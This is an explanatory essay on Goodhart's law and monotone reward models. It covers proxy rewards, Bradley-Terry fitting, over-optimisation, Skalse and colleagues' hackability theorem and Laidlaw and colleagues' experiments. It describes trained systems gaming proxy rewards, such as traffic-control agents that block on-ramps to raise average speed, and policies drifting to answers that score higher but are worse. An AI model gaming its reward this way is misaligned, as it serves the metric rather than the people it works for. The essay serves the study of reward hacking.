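# Goodhart's law and monotone reward models: how a score that rises with every good feature can still be gamed

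## Proxy rewards, optimisation and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people use it as a target. It began as a remark about the British money supply in the 1970s and was later taken up by economists, managers and education researchers. It now matters to people who train AI systems because much of that training consists of giving a system a score and letting it search, over many attempts, for whatever raises that score.

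For language models, the number often comes from a reward model, a program, usually itself a neural network, that takes an answer and returns a score. One way to make such a score look safe is to ensure that it never goes down when something good about an answer goes up. A reward with this property is called monotone, but it can still be gamed.

### Why a proxy stands in for the real goal

Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers health questions well. One answer is better than another if people would prefer it when they knew the facts and had time to think. We can represent this ranking with a function U, the true objective, where U(A) is greater than U(B) when A is the better answer. Nobody can program U directly, because people recognise a good answer more easily than they can say what makes it good. Asking clinicians to score the answers would take too long, since each answer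 takes several minutes to judge and a training run may need scores for millions. So the company optimises a different function, V, called the proxy reward, which a machine can compute quickly.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, start from a substitution found in both public policy and AI, where a regulator with incomplete knowledge cannot act on the goal itself and acts on a metric instead. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) warn in *Embedded Agency* that optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. A score that is right about 95 answers in 100 is useful for sorting ordinary answers, but a search for the highest score will tend to return one of the other five if the error raises its score.

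### Learning a score from comparisons

The usual way to get V for a language model is to show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A pick is easier to give than a mark out of ten. The standard bridge from picks to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(V(A)) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B)]))

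If V(A) = 2 and V(B) = 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick A. Training starts from the picks people made and adjusts the network's weights to make those picks as probable as possible, by minimising a penalty of −ln P for each pick. For this pair, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. The difference reflects how reliably people prefer A, not how much better A is. If 99 raters in 100 mark down a spelling mistake, the gap between the clean answer and the misspelt one is ln 99, about 4.6. If only 73 in 100 notice a wrong dose, the gap is about 1. An optimiser that can fix only one of these errors will fix the spelling, because that raises the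 score more.

### Two ways of pushing the score up

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its answers; for a language model, it is a probability distribution over answers to each question. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, repeating these steps over many rounds. Best-of-n draws n answers from the model, scores them all and keeps the top one, without changing the weights. Longer training and a larger n both increase optimisation pressure, which means a harder search for a high V.

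Either method moves probability away from the starting policy, and engineers want a common yardstick for how far. They use the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence). In words, it is the average, over answers that the new policy gives, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. In symbols, with π for the new policy, π₀ for the starting one and y for an answer:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / π₀(y)], summed over all answers y

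The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a question has two possible answers, which the starting policy gives equally often, and the trained policy gives the first 90% of the time. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. It would be zero if training had not changed the policy.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence can be calculated exactly. If no two answers tie, the selected answer's rank among all possible answers, written as a fraction u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Best-of-16 therefore moves the policy by 1.8 nats, and best-of-1,000 moves it by only 5.9, though it samples about sixty times as many answers. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, which is one reason trainers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward.

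The divergence measures only how far a policy has moved, so a move of 5 nats can make its answers better or worse. Past some point the answers often get worse, with U falling while V keeps rising. Researchers call this stage over-optimisation.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls encountering the problem as an adviser at the Bank of England. Work he did there, which the Bank published in 1970, indicated that demand for broad money (cash and bank deposits, including interest-bearing deposits) followed incomes and interest rates quite predictably. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct controls on lending and relying on interest rates instead. Commercial banks, now free to compete, offered much better rates on large deposits. Broad money grew rapidly in 1972 and 1973, and the relation broke down within a couple of years of when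 he estimated it. Narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, continued to behave as before.

Critics blamed the breakdown on loose monetary policy, and Goodhart attributes only "a large part" of it to the change of regime. But he noticed that these relations also broke down in most other developed countries, and that the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure of money the central bank had chosen to watch. This pattern led to his 1975 sentence, which he calls a jocular footnote. It held that a regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody leans on it to control something. In 1997 he dropped "tend to" and wrote that the regularity "will collapse".

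The version that most people know came later. Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) restated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the audit of British universities. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, points out that she was writing about examination performance.

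Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a harsher conclusion at about the same time as Goodhart, arguably earlier. He held that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator when they make decisions, the more pressure there is to falsify it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the very activity it was supposed to track. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Police under pressure to raise this rate had reason to go easy on a burglar who confessed to many old burglaries, including some he had probably not committed, even though this made justice worse.

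These statements make different claims, and the differences matter to anyone building a reward model, though people quote them interchangeably. Goodhart claimed that V and U stop moving together once V is used for control. Strathern claimed that a high V is then no longer evidence of a high U. These claims could both be true even if U did not change. Only Campbell claimed that pursuing an indicator damages what it is meant to measure. People who worry that training on V will produce worse answers than before are therefore worried about Campbell's law, even if they call it something else.

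### Four mechanisms

In Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four ways this happens, building on an earlier classification by Garrabrant.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. A team that drafts basketball players on height alone will get players who are less good than their height suggested. Suppose the goal U and the noise are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy V is their sum. An answer with V = 4 then has an expected U of only 2. A higher score still predicts a better answer, since an answer with V = 5 has an expected U of 2.5. Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian estimate, which shrinks the score towards typical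 values, removes the predictable overestimate. It does not necessarily find a better answer.

In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy directly does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Optimising against that model then yields longer answers that are no better.

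In extremal Goodhart, the proxy fits well over the range in which people observed it, but optimisation pushes the system out of that range. Manheim and Garrabrant point to models that leave out higher-order terms because they are small in the data. Suppose x is the number of worked examples in an answer and the true value is U = x − x²/20. On ordinary answers with no more than two examples, the squared term subtracts at most 0.2, so the proxy V = x looks like a good fit. At x = 20, V is 20 but U is back to zero, the value of an answer with no examples, and U is negative for any larger x.

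In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. In the standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that any search through a sufficiently rich space will include some candidates that implement adversarial strategies, so the agent can be one of the policies that training considers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out this mechanism on the grounds that its models were too weak for it, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Its assessment of 2022 models can't be used to rule out the mechanism in 2026 models.

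*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use as a category and that "regressional" does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection has some force here, because in the simple normal case regressional error makes scores too optimistic but leaves the order of expected values intact. An inflated score therefore does not always mean that training has started to make results worse. The category is still useful, since a builder who has never heard of it will misread ordinary inflation as something more serious.

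The order in which these problems appear matters more in practice. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimisation gets stronger, regressional effects roughly come first, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. They also stress that extremal effects can set in suddenly and with little warning. If they are right, a reward that behaves well under best-of-16 has been tested only against the mildest failures, and the others may first appear during a long run of reinforcement learning.

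### Monotone rewards, features and attributes

An ordinary reward model can make the obvious mistake of penalising a good feature. Suppose the answers with the most sources in the comparison data happened to be poor for unrelated reasons. The network may fit this by lowering the score whenever an answer cites a sixth source, and the policy will then learn to remove sources. A monotone reward cannot do that. Let V be a function of k measured quantities f₁, …, f_k, each oriented so that more is supposed to be better. V is monotone if raising any one of them, with the others fixed, never lowers V. A weighted sum with no negative weights is monotone, as is the smallest of the k quantities, and far more elaborate functions can be too.

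Monotonicity is appealing because anyone would agree that making an answer more accurate, with nothing else changed, should never lower its score. A monotone reward model applies this rule to every good feature it measures, even in regions where raters compared no answers. A policy therefore cannot gain by making an answer worse in one measured respect and leaving the rest alone.

But the person who said no was probably thinking about attributes rather than features. An attribute is something people care about in an outcome, whether or not anybody measures it, such as whether the dose is right or whether a frightened reader can follow the advice. A feature is a quantity that V takes as input, often as a proxy for an attribute, such as a fact-checking score, a readability index or a count of sources. In the health example, no feature measures honesty about what doctors do not know. The count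 of sources is a proxy for good support, but a model can raise it by citing irrelevant papers. The intuition that makes monotonicity attractive is about U and the attributes, although monotonicity itself is a property of V and the features.

Monotonicity describes what happens when one feature improves with the others fixed, but training does not hold the others fixed. An answer has limited room, so a policy that gains on one feature will often lose on another, or on an attribute that V does not take as input. If a score rewards each individual improvement, can it be optimised hard, over millions of steps that change many features at once, without producing answers that people rank below the ones training began with?

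## What a monotone reward guarantees, and where the guarantee ends

Monotonicity alone is not enough for that, but it does provide a guarantee that holds however badly the designer chose the weights. The guarantee covers only some comparisons between outcomes, and hard optimisation leads away from those. This happens even if, as we assume for now, V takes in everything people care about and every feature measures its attribute correctly. Real rewards also leave attributes out, which gives an optimiser more to exploit.

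### What dominance settles

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good in every feature and better in at least one. Suppose outcome a dominates outcome b, and the functions U and V are both strictly increasing, meaning that each rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay fixed. We can get from b to a by raising one or more features, one at a time, and each change raises both U and V. So U(a) > U(b) and V(a) > V(b), even if the two functions agree on little else. For example, if a policy update makes an answer more accurate and leaves it just as clear, the new answer is better, even if the designer got the relative weight of accuracy and clarity wrong by a factor of a hundred.

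When neither of two outcomes dominates the other, monotone rewards can rank them in either order. Suppose outcome a is higher on feature i and outcome b is higher on feature j. A weighted sum with a large enough weight on i and a weight of 1 on every other feature scores a higher. A sum with the large weight on j instead scores b higher. Both sums are strictly increasing in every feature, so someone who knows only that V is monotone has no reason to trust its order over the reverse. For example, 2x + y gives the outcome (6, 4) a score of 16 and (10, 0) a score of 20, while x + 2y gives them 14 and 10.

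Dominance determines the ranking of a smaller share of pairs as the number of features grows. If we draw two outcomes at random, and their k features vary independently and never tie, the first beats the second on every feature with probability 1/2ᵏ. The reverse is equally likely, so one dominates the other with probability 2/2ᵏ, which is half of all pairs for two features and 1 pair in 512 for ten. Real features often rise and fall together, which makes dominance more common, but with many features the ranking of most pairs still depends on the weights.

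A monotone reward never scores an outcome above one that dominates it, but it may fail to reward an improvement because it need not be strictly increasing. For example, a reward equal to the smaller of two features is 3 at (3, 3) and still 3 at (3, 7).

### Where a strong optimiser stops

An outcome is feasible if it fits within an answer's limited room, and the frontier is the set of feasible outcomes that no other feasible outcome dominates. If V is strictly increasing, an optimiser that finds the highest feasible V must end on the frontier. If it ended at an outcome b that some feasible outcome a dominated, V(a) would be greater than V(b), so b would not have the highest V.

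*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the same result for policies that incur several kinds of cost, for any strictly increasing function that combines the costs into one number. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes that a planner who does not yet know the function can keep only the policies on the frontier. If the function never falls but can stay flat, a dominated policy can tie for the best score but cannot beat the best policy on the frontier.

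By definition, no outcome on the frontier dominates another, so the guarantee doesn't cover any of the comparisons that determine where on the frontier the optimiser ends up. A planner can show people the whole frontier and let them choose, but in a training run V determines the choice.

This also explains why a monotone reward can look so good early in training. A mediocre starting policy has slack, so many changes improve one feature without lowering the others, and U and V rise together. Once the policy has used up this slack, it can raise one feature only by lowering another, and whether U and V keep rising together depends on how V trades the features off.

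### A worked example with two features

Suppose a health answer has room for 10 units of detail, x on the medical facts and y on explaining them, so x + y is at most 10. Let the true objective be U = √x + √y, because the first few units of each matter most. Let the proxy be V = 2x + y. Both U and V increase when either x or y increases. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this kind of error "misweighting", where the proxy includes the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong.

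| Outcome (x, y) | V | U | Dominates (5, 3)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 13 | 3.97 | (start) |
| (6, 4) | 16 | 4.45 | yes |
| (8, 2) | 18 | 4.24 | no |
| (9, 1) | 19 | 4.00 | no |
| (10, 0) | 20 | 3.16 | no |

The step from (5, 3) to (6, 4) raises both features, so U has to rise along with V. After that the answer is full, and every further gain in V comes out of the explanation. On the frontier y = 10 − x, so V = 10 + x, which rises all the way to x = 10. The slope of U along the frontier is

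dU/dx = 1/(2√x) − 1/(2√(10 − x))

which is negative once x is greater than 10 − x, or in other words once x exceeds y. U peaks at (5, 5) with a value of 4.47. The optimiser goes on to (10, 0), a page of facts with no explanation, which is worse than the answer it started from.

U falls slowly at first, losing 0.45 between (6, 4) and (9, 1), and then loses 0.84 over the last unit. A team that stopped checking at (9, 1) would have found that the answers were still slightly better than the original ones.

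The optimiser goes wrong because V always gives a unit of x the same weight as two units of y. Under U, a unit of x is worth √(y/x) units of y, which is 0.82 at (6, 4) and 0.33 at (9, 1), so V overvalues x by a factor of about 2.4 at the first point and 6 at the second. Getting the rate right at the start does not solve this. At (5, 3) the true rate is 0.77, so a designer might choose V = 0.77x + y. On the frontier this V rises as x falls, so the optimiser ends at (0, 10), where U is again 3.16. In this example, maximising any weighted sum with unequal weights leads to one corner or the other, and with equal weights all points on the frontier tie.

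The guarantee removes little of the danger here. By area, about 16% of the feasible outcomes that V scores above (5, 3) dominate that point, and about 45% are worse than it under U.

### Three claims that sound alike

Calling a reward monotone can mean that V rises with each feature. It can also mean that expected U rises with V, so that higher-scoring answers are better on average, or that V is an increasing transformation of U, so that V and U rank outcomes the same way. A designer can build the first property into V, but it implies neither of the others, as the move from (6, 4) to (10, 0) shows.

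Whether expected U rises with V depends on which answers people have looked at. Suppose the starting policy produces only (2, 2), (4, 3) and (6, 4). Their V scores are 6, 11 and 16, and their U values are 2.83, 3.73 and 4.45, so a validation study would find that a higher score always meant a better answer. Now add (10, 0), which has the highest V and a U of 3.16. The functions have not changed, but the claim has become false because optimisation has changed the population of answers. (Noise in V complicates the claim further, even for a fixed population.)

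If the reward V is an increasing transformation of the true utility U, the answer with the highest V also has the highest U, so V cannot be gamed. But a designer cannot establish this relationship by inspecting V, because it also depends on U, which nobody can write down.

In the literature on training language models, "monotone transformation" often means a transformation of the proxy itself. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with a calibrated score between 0 and 1. It proves that calibration preserves the ordering of the rewards, and that applying any strictly increasing function to the reward first doesn't change the calibrated score. But the ordering it preserves is V's, so if V ranks (10, 0) above (6, 4), the calibrated score does too.

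### Gambles

Even a V that puts every outcome in the right order can put policies in the wrong order. Suppose U is never negative and V = U², so that U and V rank all definite outcomes the same way. One policy gives a sure outcome with U = 2, and another gives an even chance of U = 0 or U = 3. The gamble has an expected V of (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5, against 4 for the sure outcome, but its expected U is only 1.5, against 2. A system that maximises expected V therefore takes the gamble, although people would prefer the sure outcome.

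Replacing a nonnegative utility U with U² does not change which answer best-of-n picks, because squaring preserves the ranking. It can change the choice between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an assistant does not know whether a patient takes blood thinners. Recommending a common painkiller is worth 0 if the patient takes them and 3 otherwise, while sending the patient to a pharmacist is worth 2 either way. If half of such patients take blood thinners, the painkiller averages 1.5 under U and 4.5 under U², compared with 2 and 4 for the pharmacist. An assistant trained on U² therefore recommends the painkiller, while one trained on U sends the patient to the pharmacist.

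Let p be the chance of the good result. The gamble is as good as the sure outcome under U when 3p = 2, so p is about 0.67, and under V when 9p = 4, so p is about 0.44. For any p between these two values, U and V rank the two options in opposite orders.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses such indifference points to test published reward functions. It ranks a crash below staying idle and staying idle below a successful trip, then calculates the probability of success at which the reward function rates driving and staying idle equally. It converts that probability into kilometres per collision, which people can compare with the risk they would accept. The test revealed problems in both papers that had passed an earlier, simpler test of preferences.

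*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that two rewards order all distributions over outcomes in the same way if the expected returns under one are a positive linear transformation of those under the other. So V = aU + b is a safe replacement for U if a is positive. The converse also holds. If V orders every distribution as U does, the two functions must have the same indifference points, so the levels of V must have the same relative spacing as the levels of U.

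A designer can also apply a nonlinear transformation to the reward on purpose. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) subtracts the reward of a reference answer and applies a log-sigmoid, the function ln[1/(1 + exp(−z))], so that improving a poor answer counts for more than improving a good one. For example, a gamble with an even chance of scoring 2 below the reference or 4 above it has an average raw score of 1, which beats a certain 0. After the transformation, the gamble averages −1.07 and the certain answer scores −0.69, so the order reverses. This is an improvement if people have diminishing returns of that shape. Monotonicity doesn't help in choosing between the raw and transformed rewards, because if either is monotone in the features, both are.

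The dominance guarantee applies between individual outcomes and does not carry over to averages. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) distinguishes the utility of a policy's average outcome, which is the right measure for someone who benefits from many runs, from its average utility, which is the right measure for someone who runs it once. In the two-feature example, a policy that gives (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) the other half has average features of (5, 5), so it has a higher average on both features than a policy that always gives (4, 4). But each of its answers has a U of 3.16, while (4, 4) has a U of 4. An engineer who tracks average feature scores could therefore see all of them rise while every answer got worse.

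### Hackable and unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal test of whether a proxy can go wrong in this way. Write J_U(π) for the expected true value of a policy π and J_V(π) for its expected proxy reward. The proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_V(π′) > J_V(π) and J_U(π′) < J_U(π)

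If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable. It may rate two policies as equal when one is better, but it never reverses a strict preference. The test does not depend on which policies an optimiser visits or in what order. Skalse and colleagues defend this by arguing that deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and can produce sudden changes in behaviour.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates the test with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally, so the true weights are [1, 1, 1]. A proxy that rewards only the attic, with weights [1, 0, 0], is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. A proxy with weights [1, 1, 0] is unhackable. It scores the attic above the kitchen, which the owner values equally, but it never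 scores a worse outcome above a better one. Both proxies have non-negative weights and are therefore monotone in the rooms cleaned, so monotonicity does not distinguish the hackable proxy from the unhackable one.

Giving features equal weight when their true values differ can also be harmless or harmful. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Any two rooms are then worth at least 2.5 and any single room at most 2, so counting rooms never reverses a preference. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy becomes hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, although they are worth only 2.5.

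These conclusions assume that the robot follows a fixed plan. If it can act at random, the safe proxy, [1, 1, 0], is no longer safe. For example, one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten. The first policy scores 1 on the proxy and the second scores 0.9 on average, but their average values to the owner are 1 and 1.9.

### The theorem for all stochastic policies

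This is an instance of a general result. A stochastic policy is one that may choose its actions at random. Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and they call two rewards equivalent if they put all the policies in the same order. Their theorem holds for any environment with finitely many states and actions. On the set of all stochastic policies, if two non-trivial rewards are unhackable with respect to each other, they are equivalent. (The paper's abstract states that one of the rewards must be constant, which leaves out equivalent pairs such as V = 2U.)

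One question with three possible answers shows why. The answers have U values of 3, 2 and 0, and V = U², so their V values are 9, 4 and 0. A policy assigns a probability to each answer, and J_U and J_V are the expected values of U and V under that policy. Suppose the policy starts with a probability of one third on each answer. If 0.18 then moves from the middle answer, with 0.10 going to the best answer and 0.08 to the worst, J_V rises by 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18, but J_U falls by 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.06.

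Such a shift exists because the policies with the same J_U as the starting one form a straight line through it, and so do the policies with the same J_V. If the two lines cross, a wedge between them contains policies with higher J_V and lower J_U, which an optimiser can reach if it can adjust all the probabilities freely. There is no such wedge only if the lines coincide. In that case V is a linear function of U and ranks policies either the same way as U or in exactly the reverse order.

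The full proof extends this to tasks with many steps. It replaces the probabilities of answers with visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Expected reward is still a weighted sum of these counts, and the lines become higher-dimensional planes. The argument needs only one policy around which every small adjustment is allowed. Skalse and colleagues show that such a policy exists even among only those that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic, so neither restriction avoids the result.

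*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which studies systems that plan with a learned simulation of their environment, derives the theorem differently. It compares the directions in which the two expected values rise fastest. If these directions differ at any policy, some small step raises one value and lowers the other. If they agree everywhere, both values rank all policies in the same order.

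The theorem does not cover a real language model, because a network with a fixed number of weights cannot adjust the probability of every possible text independently. But the argument about directions also applies to the weights. Unless J_V and J_U rise fastest in exactly the same direction, some small change to the weights raises J_V and lowers J_U. I don't expect the two directions to match exactly for any reward learned from data, and making the reward monotone does not make them match.

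### What changes for a finite set of policies

If the set of policies is finite, there are unhackable proxies that are neither trivial nor equivalent to U. Skalse and colleagues prove this by starting with a proxy V = U and changing it gradually until it becomes −U. This reverses every strict preference, and because the change is gradual, each one must pass through a tie first. At the first tie, V no longer distinguishes between some policies that U ranks differently, but it has not reversed any of U's strict preferences.

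*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found a small gap in this theorem. The theorem requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. If they do, the first tie under the proxy makes every policy tie, so the proxy becomes trivial. Two policies' visit counts always lie on a line, so if U separates the two policies, a non-trivial V either agrees with U or reverses it.

The theorem shows that an unhackable proxy exists, but finding it this way requires knowing how U orders the policies. The finite case is still useful because a team can check a proxy directly. If it has trained five models and must choose one, it has only ten pairs to compare, and it can ask people to rank the models and see whether V reverses any pair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which calls the definition "particularly strict", narrows the set to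 two policies, the one that is optimal for the repaired reward and a reference policy. That is close to what a builder wants to know, but the result applies only to those two policies, and further training produces a new one.

### Is the test too strict to be useful?

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", partly because it counts reversals that an optimiser is unlikely to reach. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, which would have a low V and a high U. This makes the proxy hackable, but a robot will not pass through that policy while learning to wash dishes. They do worry about simple policies with a low V and a high U, because training may reach these early and lead people to trust the proxy before U falls. The outcome (6, 4) corresponds to such a policy in the two-feature example.

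The test also treats all reversals alike. Moving from (5, 5) to (5.5, 4.5) raises V from 15 to 15.5 and lowers U by 0.006. Moving from (5, 5) to (10, 0) lowers U by 1.31, more than two hundred times as much. Either move is enough to make V hackable, but only the second should concern a builder.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and replace it. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or the language model before reinforcement learning. A function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. The move from (5, 3) to (10, 0) is hacking by this definition. If training had started at (1, 1), where U is 2, the same end point would count as an improvement,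 even though U could have reached 4.47. The definition covers harm relative to the starting point but not missed gains, which seems right for judging safety but less so for judging quality.

They tested it in five settings. In the traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow. The true reward is low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Cars optimised for the proxy blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Its last column divides the loss from optimising the proxy by the gain from training on the true reward.

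| Setting | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward | Loss ÷ gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 41 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 18 |
| Pandemic mitigation | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 1.8 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | 1.3 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run | n/a |

All five proxies fail the strict test, since optimising each of them lowered the true reward. But the loss was about as large as the available gain in the gridworld and forty-one times as large in traffic. An engineer might accept the first risk with some monitoring and should refuse the second, and the word "hackable" does not distinguish them. (For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it because they found that it could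 be hacked as well.)

A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues report that the experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* found hacking in five of nine settings. If their theorem extends to those larger environments, every proxy there that was not equivalent to the true reward was hackable, including those that caused no trouble. They still conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim about safe optimization goes further than the theorem, which shows that a bad step exists but not that training takes it or that the step is large. Their practical advice, which is easier to accept, is to use the reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validate the policy itself before deploying it.

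The strict test is most useful for checking claims that a reward is safe because of its mathematical form. If a designer claims that a reward is safe under any amount of optimisation because it is monotone, the theorem refutes the claim unless V also orders policies exactly as U does. The test is nearly useless for choosing between two imperfect rewards, because both will fail it. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines the conditions under which maximising a proxy does harm, which is closer to the question a designer faces.

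The test can account for the size of a reversal by ignoring small ones. For learned simulations, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts a reversal only if both values change by more than a chosen margin ε. Skalse and colleagues suggest something similar for rewards, but with the margin applied only to the true value. With a margin of 0.1 on U, the step from (5, 5) to (5.5, 4.5) no longer counts against V, but the move to (10, 0) still does.

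Another way is to bound how far V can overstate an improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) assumes a ceiling on the error that depends on distance from the base policy. It shows that the largest overestimate the optimiser can reach is then no greater than the ceiling at the greatest distance it can travel. For example, if V and U use the same scale and V can overstate a gain by at most 2 points at that distance, then a rise of 3 in V means that U has risen by at least 1. This bound is for the worst case, and an actual optimiser may find much less error. The bound is only as good as the ceiling, which monotonicity does not supply and someone has to estimate for each reward model.

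## Building a reward model that is monotone, and checking that it is

A reward model trained on comparisons in the usual way gives no dominance guarantee, because nothing in its training makes it monotone. It is usually a language model that turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The weights can be positive or negative, and none of the numbers is labeled as a feature such as accuracy, so a designer cannot tell which weight should be positive.

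### How a good feature gets a negative weight

Naming the features does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose a team measures accuracy, x, and clarity, y, and fits V = ax + by to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry penalty. Careful writers do well on both features, so the two scores tend to rise together in the data. Suppose the true weights are 0.5 for accuracy and 0.2 for clarity. In 20 pairs, the better answer scores 2 points higher on both features. In another 20, it scores 2 points higher on accuracy and 1 point higher on clarity. Raters should pick the better answer about 80% of the time in the first group and 77% in the second.

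Now suppose they happen to pick it in 15 of the (2, 2) pairs and 16 of the (2, 1) pairs. With two weights, the fit can match both rates exactly:

2a + 2b = ln(15/5) = 1.10 and 2a + b = ln(16/4) = 1.39

Subtracting gives b = −0.29, so a = 0.84. The fitted reward penalises clarity, although every rater valued it. The two rates come out in the wrong order about one time in three with samples of this size, and less than one time in a hundred with 2,000 pairs of each kind.

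More data helps only if some pairs separate the features. If every pair were a (2, 2) pair, the data would determine only a + b, and a weight of −1 on clarity would fit as well as any other as long as a + b stayed the same.

### Unanimous preferences that the fit reverses

Even complete data without errors can produce a reward that violates dominance. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that Bradley-Terry fitting can score one answer above another when every rater prefers the other. They assume that each answer is a fixed list of features and that the reward must be a weighted sum of them. Each rater also has a weighted sum, with weights that may differ from other raters', and ranks all the answers by it without mistakes. The theorem covers a wide class of convex penalties, so replacing the Bradley-Terry penalty with another common one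 would not help. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out a wrong value in the published proof, which they say can be corrected without losing the result.)

Raters can all prefer one answer to another even if it does not dominate, meaning that it is not better in every respect. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) connects agreement to dominance by letting each voter stand for a principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. An answer that all the voters prefer is then better in every respect.

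Their construction needs only four answers for a weighted sum. Suppose two votes in three go by accuracy alone and the third goes by clarity alone, and both features are measured relative to an ordinary answer at (0, 0). The other answers are at (0.001, 0.001), (1.52, −2.04) and (1.88, −2.75). The last two are more accurate than the ordinary answer but much less clear, so the votes on them are split. If we ignore the tiny gap between the first two answers, the scores that best match the votes are 0 for both of them, 0.52 for the third and 0.88 for the fourth. The only weighted sum that produces these scores is −x − y, where x is accuracy and y is clarity. With the gap included, the fitted weights are about −0.92 and −0.94, so a policy trained on this reward would learn to make answers less accurate and less clear.

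The only unanimous preference in this data is for the answer at (0.001, 0.001) over the one at (0, 0), and the fit reverses it. If the lead were larger than about 0.013 on each feature, the fit would order the pair correctly. A team inspecting the data would see one near-tie in the wrong order and might reasonably ignore it. But the weights are dangerous because an optimiser follows them far beyond the four answers.

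Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to disagreement among voters. When voters split on a pair, a large gap in score raises the loss whichever option scores higher, which limits the size of the weights. Contested pairs with large differences mostly determine the weights, so a small difference that everyone agrees on has little influence.

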